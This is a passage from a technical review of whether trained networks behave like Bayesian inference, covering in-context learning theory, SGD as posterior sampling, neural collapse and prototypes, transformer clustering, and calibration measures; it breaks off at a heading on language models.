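Since the excess loss is an average, it can be small while some predictions are badly wrong. Suppose a network matches the posterior predictive everywhere except in contexts that occur once in a thousand, where its KL divergence is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). These errors add only 0.001 nat to the expected loss.

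An error of 1 nat is large. A network makes this error if it predicts heads with 96.5 percent probability when the correct probability is 50 percent. An average error of 0.001 nat could come from making this error in one prediction out of a thousand, or from predicting 52.2 percent in every context where the right answer is 50. Someone who knows only the loss cannot distinguish a network that is slightly off everywhere from one that is nearly certain, without justification, in a few places.

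The average excess loss limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.001 nat, errors of 1 nat or more can affect at most one context in a thousand, and errors of 0.1 nat or more at most one in a hundred. But these limits hold only when contexts appear as often as they did in training. If the whole excess comes from 1-nat errors on one context in a thousand, a test that draws half its questions from those contexts will have an average error of 0.5 nat.

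Such a test is realistic, because people often prompt language models with text in formats that were uncommon in training. The size of the gap is also unknown for natural language, because nobody can compute the lowest possible loss.

### From documents to prompts

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, even when the prompt is an unlikely text. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although a biography would normally go on from a nationality to an occupation, not to a new person's name. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the model has reached the ideal optimum and examines whether exact Bayesian prediction would still give the right answer for such prompts.

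Their model of text is a mixture of hidden Markov models. In each one, an unobserved state changes at random and emits a visible token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. A latent concept θ sets the probabilities of moving between states, and each training document uses one concept throughout. A prompt consists of n independent examples that share a concept θ* and are separated by, for example, line breaks.

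The ideal model averages its predictions over concepts, so it answers correctly if the posterior settles on θ*. Relative to θ*, the posterior weight of another concept is the ratio of their priors times exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

If rₙ(θ) approaches a negative constant, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Within each example, every token provides evidence against θ, on average equal to a KL divergence. The unnatural jumps between examples can provide misleading evidence in its favour. Xie and colleagues therefore require, for every wrong concept,

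Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where the sum runs over the k tokens of an example and the terms on the right limit the misleading evidence from its unusual start and from the separator.

Suppose, for illustration, that each token contributes 0.25 nat and the misleading evidence is at most 1.5 nats per example. Each eight-token example then leaves at least 0.5 nat of useful evidence. Ten such examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 150, and twenty by a factor of about 22,000. Five-token examples supply only 1.25 nats each, so the guarantee fails.

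Under this condition, Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the probabilities may still be wrong. When some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, they prove that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, because concepts that are hard to tell apart give similar outputs. The proofs also assume that training included the prompt's concept, and that this concept gives every transition between hidden states a nonzero probability.

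Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text generated from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens for training. Both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. Transformers trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples, and those trained on random transitions also failed to learn from the prompt. The network also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training.

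The results also show that the loss can be a poor indicator of performance on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 examples of ten tokens each, the networks performed as follows.

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
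| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The difference between the two larger transformers is within the error margins, but the LSTM's lead is not, even though its loss was slightly higher than theirs. Changing the order of four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. Exact Bayesian predictions might also depend on order here, because the examples are not independent under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement with the exact posterior predictive, so their results support the general account but don't show how closely the networks followed it.

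### When SGD samples from a weight posterior

The theorem about predictions assumes unlimited data. With unlimited data, a weight posterior would normally narrow until all the weight settings it covers gave the same predictions. The claim about the weight posterior concerns the uncertainty that remains when data are limited and many different networks fit them.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, analyses one case, in which the learning rate is constant and the loss includes the prior, so that the minimum is the most probable setting of the weights. SGD moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it, because each small batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. Over a long run, the weights follow a stationary distribution. If its centre and spread match those of the posterior, stopping at a random moment amounts to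 drawing a sample from the posterior.

With a single weight, the match comes down to one equation. Let N be the number of training examples, S the batch size, ε the learning rate, A the curvature of the loss at the minimum and C the variance of the gradient from one example to another. Then

variance under SGD = εC / (2SA)

variance of the posterior = 1 / (NA)

The two variances are equal when ε = 2S/(NC). With N = 10,000 examples, batches of S = 10 and C = 1, this gives a learning rate of ε = 0.002. Doubling the learning rate would double SGD's variance, so SGD samples from the posterior only if someone tunes the learning rate to make the variances match.

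With many weights, one learning rate may not be enough to make SGD match the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), it would be enough if the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and did not change as the weights move. Near the minimum of a well-specified model, however, standard statistical theory predicts that the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. The curvature then cancels out of the formula for SGD, so the weights spread equally in all directions. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 25 in another. The posterior's standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.002, but SGD with a learning rate of 0.002 gives 0.01 for both. Mandt and colleagues correct for such mismatches with a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient differently in different directions.

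Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss near the minimum is a bowl that rises in every direction. These assumptions exclude much of ordinary deep learning. Mandt and colleagues say that they often fail early in training, when SGD is still searching for a minimum, and that little can be said about this phase in general. Their result therefore describes the spread of the weights around one minimum, not which minimum SGD finds. It also excludes the flat directions of large networks, along which the weights can change without affecting the loss. Programmers often lower the learning rate towards zero as training ends, which shrinks the SGD distribution towards a point while the posterior keeps its width.

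### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard and colleagues compare the functions that networks learn, which avoids the geometry of individual minima. In their main experiment, they trained a million networks from random starting weights to distinguish even from odd digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST digit collection. They stopped training each network when it first classified all the training images correctly, then counted how often each function appeared. A function here is a list of labels for 100 test images, so there are about 10³⁰ possible functions.

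Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They drew a million functions from this posterior too. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior draws. The probabilities of these functions under SGD and under the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior.

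A factor of ten is a close match when the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it would be too imprecise for reading accurate uncertainties from the frequencies. The experiment used squared-error loss because the posterior for cross-entropy needs a further approximation. With cross-entropy, the correlation was still strong but the probabilities agreed less closely, and Mingard and colleagues suspect the approximation is the cause.

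The agreement extended to clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and to several variants of SGD. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Some differences clearly came from the optimiser. With cross-entropy and Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

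The match weakened much more when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 percent of the training labels. Only 24.3 percent of training runs then ended at functions that also appeared in the posterior sample, although those functions still held 99.3 percent of the posterior probability. The test error was 13.4 percent for training and 5.8 percent for the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results by the sizes of regions in weight space. On clean data, a few simple functions occupy regions many orders of magnitude larger than the others, so random sampling and gradient descent both tend to land in them. Corrupted labels make the sizes less unequal, so the details of the optimiser matter more. If this is right, the close match on clean data is weak evidence that SGD performs Bayesian sampling, since other search methods that favour large regions would probably match the posterior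 there too.

### Comparisons with a sampled posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the weight posterior of finite networks directly. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior and records where it goes. The method is exact if it runs for long enough, but it needs an enormous amount of computation. For one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it took the equivalent of 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

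A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random initial weights. If each training run were a draw from the posterior, a large ensemble would closely approximate the Bayesian average. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles did not closely approximate it. On image and text classification, the sampled posterior was more accurate than both a single SGD network and an ensemble, and gave higher probabilities to the correct labels. The ensembles' predictions were about as close to the sampled posterior's as those of a standard approximate sampler, and closer than those of variational inference, a common Bayesian approximation.

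The difference reversed on corrupted photographs. The sampled posterior was the least robust of all the methods, and at high levels of corruption even a single SGD network did better. So ordinary training favours networks that are more robust to corruption than typical draws from this posterior. The comparison depends on the prior, a broad Gaussian over the weights, and a different prior could move the posterior closer to SGD. The sampling was also imperfect, since separate runs gave similar predictions for most test images but did not cover the same regions of weight space.

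A tempered posterior might match SGD better. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier reported that Bayesian networks needed a "cold" posterior, one sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes, to compete with SGD. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of that effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), and they got good results on ordinary test data without tempering. They found, however, that a colder posterior was more robust to noise in the inputs. This result is compatible with the tempered version of the claim that Hennick and De Baerdemacker defend, but it does not test how often SGD reaches particular weights.

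*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) used the Hamiltonian samples as its reference and found that, in a number of settings, adding random regularisation such as dropout to an ensemble's members brought it closer to the posterior than a regular ensemble. Plain training therefore did not give the best available approximation in those settings. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of approximately Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones generally did as well or better on data like the training data. This favours ordinary ensembles for prediction, but a method can predict well without approximating the posterior, as Izmailov and colleagues also warn.

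### One network or many

Even if SGD sampled exactly from the weight posterior, a single network's predicted probabilities would not be the Bayesian prediction, which is an average over posterior samples. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for some CIFAR-10 images, successive samples alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. Any one of these networks would be confident about such an image, and some would be wrong. A result about the distribution of training runs therefore supports conclusions about how a large collection of networks would behave and which functions training is likely to find.

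The posterior-predictive theorem applies to a single network, but it describes an ideal, so it cannot establish how close a particular network is to that ideal. Measuring this requires a task whose correct posterior predictive is known, so that the network's predictions can be compared with it in rare contexts as well as common ones.

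## Observation: clusters and prototypes in trained networks

Prototype specialisation is the easiest of the three behaviours to check in an ordinary network, because anyone with access to the network can inspect where inputs lie in its internal representations. Image classifiers show it in an extreme form. Their training images have class labels, but the loss depends only on the output probabilities, so nothing explicitly requires images of the same class to lie close together inside the network.

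### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer of an image classifier converts each image into a feature vector h. A final linear layer gives each class c a score, w_c · h + b_c, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked the feature vectors of the training images, and the average vector of each class, as training went on. They observed four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

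- The feature vectors of each class converge on the class mean, so that the variation within classes becomes negligible compared with the distances between them.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and point in directions that are equally far apart, and as far apart as possible.
- The weight vector w_c of each class lines up with the class mean.
- The network's answers come to agree with a simple rule that picks the class whose mean is nearest to h.

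Means arranged this way form a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so for ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs. Every class had the same number of examples. Training continued for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. The four trends persisted throughout this late period, which Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training and date from 99.9 percent training accuracy (99.6 percent for ImageNet). *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that signs of collapse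 appear before the terminal phase and then strengthen gradually.

Training through the terminal phase raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and image collection, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. Accuracy fell in the other three, by as much as 2.7 points for DenseNet on ImageNet.

Despite the name, neural collapse isn't a failure. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts it with model collapse, the deterioration of generative models that train on their own output.

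### Why cross-entropy favours the simplex

One common way to explain the simplex is to treat the feature vectors as free variables, as if the earlier layers could place each training image anywhere. One then minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The penalty stands in for weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the weights towards zero.

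Within-class collapse follows from convexity. With the weight vectors fixed, the cross-entropy for a given label is a convex function of the feature vector h, so moving all the feature vectors of a class to their average cannot raise the class's average loss. It also reduces the length penalty unless the vectors already coincide, so at the minimum all the feature vectors of a class are identical.

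To see where the points go, write z_k for the score of class k (leaving out the biases) and y for the correct class. The loss on an example is

log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Let m be the average amount by which the correct score exceeds the wrong ones. For a given m, the loss is lowest when all the wrong scores are equal, which gives log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−m)). The average margin itself is

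m = C/(C − 1) × (w_y − w̄) · h

where w̄ is the average weight vector. For vectors of fixed length, m is largest when h points in the same direction as w_y − w̄, so features and weights line up. The simplex satisfies all of these conditions at once. The agreement with the nearest-mean rule then follows, because Papyan and colleagues prove that a classifier with collapsed classes and a simplex of means chooses the nearest mean, both for squared error and for the widest-margin solution that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the features are fixed.

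The argument depends on the network being flexible enough to place its training images freely, and on each image having only one label. If the same image appeared with two labels, no single position could match both class means.

### Many classes, rare classes and language

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the possible next tokens. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models violate all the usual conditions for neural collapse. A simplex of C points needs at least C − 1 dimensions, but language models have far more tokens than dimensions. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency, the same context can precede different tokens, and training normally stops after a few passes through the data.

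Wu and Papyan summarise earlier studies that examined some of these violations separately. When there are too many classes for a simplex, the class means can still spread evenly over a sphere. When some classes are much rarer than others, the classifier vectors of the rare classes can merge, an effect known as minority collapse. Memorising wrong labels tends to degrade the collapsed geometry.

Wu and Papyan trained language models with 3.4 million to 205 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, but the models' feature vectors had only 64 to 1,024 dimensions. To separate the effect of collapse from that of size, they also trained 21 copies of one small model, varying only the order of the training data, and correlated the measures of collapse with the loss on held-out text.

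| Property | Effect of larger models and longer training | R² with held-out loss, same-size models |
|---|---|---|
| Small variation within classes | Improves | 0.19 |
| Equal angles between class means | Average overlap falls, but becomes less even | 0.22 |
| Even spread over a sphere | Improves | 0.49 |
| Weights aligned with class means | No consistent improvement | 0.32 |
| Agreement with nearest-mean rule | Improves | 0.49 |

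Language models therefore move towards prototypes without reaching neural collapse. The alignment between weights and means, which makes the prototype picture fit image classifiers so well, did not develop reliably with size. The first correlation in the table is weak evidence, since its p-value is 0.0485 and it is one of seven tests. The correlations for even spread and nearest-mean agreement are much stronger evidence. Wu and Papyan caution that the findings from the 21 copies may not hold for larger models.

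### Sharp prototypes and vanishing softness

Neural collapse favours prototype specialisation over soft clustering. During the terminal phase of training, the predicted probability of the correct class on training images approaches 1 and the probabilities of the other classes approach 0. The assignment therefore becomes hard on those images, leaving no uncertainty to track.

The collapsed geometry still has the mathematical form of soft assignment. Once the weights line up with the class means μ_c, and the means are equally long, expanding the squared distance shows that the score of class c is

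−(α/2) |h − μ_c|² + a term that is the same for every class

provided the biases favour no class. The number α measures how long the weight vectors are relative to the means. A softmax of these scores equals the responsibilities in a mixture of equally common, round Gaussians centred on the class means, each with variance 1/α. A fully collapsed classifier therefore computes the E-step of a mixture model.

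Whether these responsibilities are correct depends on α. Suppose three classes, A, B and C, have means at a distance of 1 from their common centre. One input is a training image at μ_A, the mean of class A. Another is a held-out image between the prototypes of A and B, at 0.6 μ_A + 0.4 μ_B.

| α | Probability of A for the training image | Probabilities of A, B and C for the held-out image |
|---|---|---|
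| 2 | 0.91 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 20 | above 0.999999 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 |

The prototypes and the nearest-mean decision are the same in every row. Only the width of the implied Gaussians changes, and with it the classifier's uncertainty about the held-out image. The responsibilities are right only if held-out images scatter around their class means with a variance of about 1/α. Collapsed training images cannot be used to estimate that variance, because their own scatter is nearly zero and a larger α always lowers their loss. Weight decay and the length of training are the main limits on α, and programmers usually choose both for other reasons.

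Held-out images keep some scatter. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapses on its training images but not on test images. Papyan and colleagues' ResNet also can't have collapsed fully on CIFAR-10's test images, because it classified only 89.4 percent of them correctly, and the other 10.6 percent can't have landed on the mean of their own class. They found that networks' decisions increasingly match the nearest-mean rule on test images too, but that result compares only final decisions and would hold in every row of the table above.

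*Limitations of Neural Collapse* also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data is associated with worse performance on test data or new tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that prototypes sharpen because the network is learning the true structure of the classes. Complete collapse also maps all of a class's training examples to the same point, so images in a "dog" class would no longer differ by breed, whereas a mixture model could keep a component for each breed.

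Soft predictions survive training best when the same input appears in the data with different outcomes. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and Wu and Papyan report that a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those cases. A language model gives identical contexts identical feature vectors, so this vector cannot equal both the mean for commas and the mean for whatever else follows. The loss is lowest when the comma gets a probability of about 0.75, and further training on the same stories does not change that optimum. But if an ambiguous photograph appears only once in the training data, with one label, the network can lower its loss by becoming certain of that label, even if careful human judges would disagree about it.

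Wu and Papyan cite a related study of inputs with several labels, in which the mean for each combination of labels settled at the average of the means for the individual labels. Positions between prototypes can therefore be meaningful, but a picture that contains both a dog and a beach is different from one that might show either. Intermediate probabilities may still be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match the actual frequencies. In particular, they may be overconfident if α is too large.

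### Transformers that cluster unlabelled points

In image classification, the labels define the groups. EM addresses the harder problem of finding groups without labels. Several researchers have studied whether transformers can solve this problem when given points from a Gaussian mixture.

Some results in *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (2025) show only that suitable weights exist. Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that each layer of a transformer performs one round of Lloyd's algorithm, a relative of EM that assigns each point entirely to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. Points attend to centres to find their assignments, and centres attend to points to compute the averages. The attention scores for assignment are negative squared distances, and the softmax has to be infinitely sharp. With an ordinary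 softmax for the assignments and no softmax for the averaging, the same design performs soft k-means, in which a point can belong partly to several clusters.

In *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer can closely approximate Lloyd's algorithm. Their proof doesn't cover EM's soft responsibilities, because Lloyd's algorithm assigns each point to a single cluster. The construction uses 3 + 3k layers per round for k clusters, or 15 layers for four clusters. In their main experiments, however, a transformer with only three layers learned to separate four clusters, so it can't have been using that construction. It was trained on the correct cluster labels, and the reported scores measure how well its grouping agrees with the correct one, not whether its probabilities match the true responsibilities. He, Chen and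 colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the weights that minimise the training loss, whereas in practice the weights come from stochastic gradient descent.

Clarkson and colleagues came closer to testing what training finds. They trained a one-layer version of their transformer, with an ordinary softmax, from random weights to reduce a smoothed version of the k-means objective (the sum of squared distances from points to their nearest centres). Each task had 512 points in 32 dimensions and ten clusters. They applied the trained layer repeatedly to each of 320 new tasks. The average logarithm of the objective fell to about 5, compared with 5.25 for Lloyd's algorithm, and the advantage held for problems with 128 to 2,048 points.

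The trained network learned something different from Lloyd's algorithm. Its attention was sparse, so it moved towards hard assignments without an infinitely sharp softmax. In the step that updates the centres, its attention pattern differed significantly from the one in the construction. This is stronger evidence than a difference in individual weights, because many weight settings can implement the same algorithm. Training found an effective clustering method, but the evidence doesn't identify it as EM, and the network was explicitly trained to cluster.

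Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, removed the labels and the explicit clustering objective. Their simplified layer had two attention heads, each with one adjustable direction and no softmax. They trained it to reproduce each point from a weighted sum of all the input points. The points came from two equally common clusters whose centres were perpendicular vectors of length 1. Maulen-Soto and colleagues proved that the two heads converge on the two centres (up to a sign) if each head starts perpendicular to the centre the other head will learn. Choosing such a start requires knowing the centres in advance.

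From other starting points, each head learned a blend of both centres. In the noise-free case with centres e₁ and e₂, heads pointing along (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₂ − e₁)/√2 produce the same output as heads pointing along e₁ and e₂, as does any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. The loss therefore determines the plane that contains the clusters, but not where they lie in it. To obtain prototypes, Maulen-Soto and colleagues added a penalty on pairs of heads that respond to the same point. Averaged over points, the penalised quantity is 0 for heads at the two centres and 1/4 for the blended pair. With the penalty, the heads ended up within about 0.001 of the centres when the clusters were well separated, and within 0.1 when they overlapped heavily.

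They also show that an attention layer with no trained weights can replace each point with a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. Output that looks like clustering is therefore not enough evidence that training produced it.

### Prototypes without probability

The derivation of the simplex used only a loss that rewards separating the classes and a penalty on long vectors. It used no latent variables, priors or posteriors. On this account, images gather around prototypes because that arrangement separates the classes by a wide margin with the shortest vectors, and a probabilistic interpretation is optional.

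Several findings favour this explanation. Wu and Papyan found that stronger weight decay led to stronger collapse, as we would expect if the penalty on long vectors matters. They also cite studies that found collapse under other losses, and Papyan and colleagues' proof for squared error also supports the explanation. Squared error has no log-sum-exp, so its gradients are not responsibilities. Oursland's responsibility-weighted gradients may explain how prototypes form under cross-entropy, but prototypes can evidently form without them.

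Papyan and colleagues also derive the simplex probabilistically. They imagine a sender who transmits one of C equally likely messages as a vector of limited length, to which the channel adds Gaussian noise. As the noise becomes very small, the set of vectors that minimises the receiver's errors is a simplex, and the receiver should choose the vector nearest to the signal it receives. The simplex is therefore a good arrangement for inference. However, the theorem assumes that within-class variation is nearly zero, so it cannot explain why training removes that variation. It also covers only the choice of the most probable class, so it implies nothing about whether the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

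Mixture inference and class separation predict the same prototypes but differ in what they predict for inputs between them. A classifier performing mixture inference should give these inputs probabilities equal to the responsibilities implied by the actual scatter of the inputs, while one that only separates classes could give them any probabilities that keep the training loss low. The geometry of collapsed training data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because nearly all the probabilities in that data are close to 0 or 1.

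Older work tried to derive the network itself from a probabilistic model. *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016) introduced the Deep Rendering Mixture Model, in which an image patch is a template plus Gaussian noise. The template depends on the object's class and on nuisance variables such as its position, and a switch a, equal to 0 or 1, determines whether the template appears in the patch. To find the most probable explanation of a patch, one computes how well each template matches and maximises over the unobserved variables. If u is a template's match score, maximising a × u over the switch gives u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a ReLU. Maximising over positions gives max-pooling, which keeps the largest response in a neighbourhood, and using the same templates everywhere in the image gives a convolution. Stacking such models reproduces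 the operations of a deep convolutional network.

The model by Patel and colleagues gives ordinary layers a precise probabilistic meaning, but the inference is limited. It finds the single most probable configuration and discards the rest of the posterior. They also trained the model with a hard version of EM and left the soft version for future work. The model ties each bias to the length of its template, whereas real networks adjust weights and biases independently, so Patel and colleagues dropped that constraint to make the model match real networks. A trained convolutional network therefore performs the same operations as their model, but its weights need not correspond to templates in any mixture.

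## Observation: how well stated probabilities match outcomes

The remaining behaviour on Oursland's list is uncertainty tracking. Researchers can check a network's uncertainty input by input on artificial tasks with a known posterior, but nobody knows the correct probability for a photograph or a trivia question. For those, researchers can collect many predictions and compare the stated probabilities with how often the predictions were correct.

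### Calibration and its measures

A classifier's confidence is the probability that it gives to its top answer. The classifier is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the mismatch to one number. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

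ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 predictions.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.08, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin. The gap in the bottom bin amounts to a single prediction and could easily be luck. Such chance gaps in small bins inflate the ECE of even a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration within a family of models.

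Calibration is a much weaker property than inference. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but uses no information about the particular day. A second forecaster reads a barometer and announces 90 percent on a fifth of the days and 15 percent on the rest. If it rains at those rates on those days, she is perfectly calibrated too. Both forecasters have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, although her average cross-entropy is 0.58 bits and the first forecaster's is 0.88.

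The measure AUROC does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting as half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, which is chance, and the one with the barometer scores 0.79. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast would ruin the calibration and leave the AUROC unchanged.

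Even a forecaster who does well on both measures may be ignoring useful evidence. Suppose a forecaster draws coins from the bag in which every bias is equally common, tosses each one ten times, and predicts the eleventh toss from the first alone. Given only the first toss, the correct probability of heads is 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. These forecasts are calibrated and better than chance, but they ignore the other nine tosses.

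### When training yields calibration

The posterior predictive minimises expected cross-entropy and is calibrated. Real networks fall short of that optimum, so it can't explain why many of them are calibrated anyway. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a much weaker condition that is enough for calibration. It applies to proper losses, such as cross-entropy and squared error, for which stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss.

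A network that gives probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function κ can lower its expected loss by replacing each stated probability v with κ(v), without using the input. If the outcome is "yes" 60 percent of the time when the network gives 0.8, replacing 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the average squared error on those inputs by 0.2², or 0.04. If the stated probabilities already match the frequencies, no replacement helps, because the loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

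A real network can't easily compute a κ that jumps about, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle adjustments, v + η(v), where η changes no faster than v does. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of (outcome − v) × η(v) over such functions with values between −1 and 1. For squared error,

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest reduction in loss ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

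If no gentle adjustment can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy, with the adjustment applied to the logits.

Minimising a proper loss can still produce miscalibrated probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which points labelled 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and points labelled 1 from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two labels are equally likely, and outside that range the label is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best such curve gives a point at 0.9 a probability of about 0.79 when the true probability is 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

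A deep network can represent the missing adjustment with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that well-trained networks are calibrated because training would already have made any improvement that simple. They prove this for some idealised procedures, such as exactly minimising the loss plus a complexity penalty, provided that post-processing adds little to the penalty. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a related guarantee for training with an L₂ penalty, which discourages large parameters. The conjecture remains informal for ordinary SGD.

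The condition concerns the loss on new data, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on the training set. It also involves no latent variable, prior or posterior. The forecaster who always announces 30 percent satisfies it, because replacing "30 percent" with another number would not improve her score. So if the conjecture is right, a flexible pattern fitter should also be calibrated.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2021

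Early tests of modern networks found poor calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small, older five-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the older network. Most of the networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent. Calibration error grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay.

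Guo and colleagues traced the problem to the late part of training, when a network lowers its training loss mainly by becoming more confident. During this part of one run, the ResNet's cross-entropy on test images rose while its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent. Training was still improving the network's choice of class but making its probabilities worse.

Temperature scaling, a very simple remedy for miscalibration, divides every logit by one number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labelled images. It leaves the top answer unchanged, and it cut the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. In a fully collapsed classifier, a temperature above 1 widens the implied Gaussians around the prototypes.

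Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate factor for each class, and the factors came out nearly equal, so the error was mostly one of overall scale. This mildly supports the mixture reading of classifiers, since a single number could not have corrected probabilities that were wrong in many unrelated ways. But the right scale came from a second fit to held-out labels, not from ordinary training.

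By 2021, calibration had improved. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several recent ones, including the Vision Transformer, were highly accurate and well calibrated without any correction. Błasiok and colleagues attribute such improvements to larger training sets. Older classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, but with a very large set, lowering the training loss lowers the loss on new data by almost as much.

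The measurements by Minderer and colleagues give that explanation little support. They compared models of one ResNet design that had first been trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. For the smaller size of that design, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 percent, respectively. All three models had then been trained further on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, which may have hidden an effect of the earlier data. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters more, but call this speculation.

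### Language models before post-training

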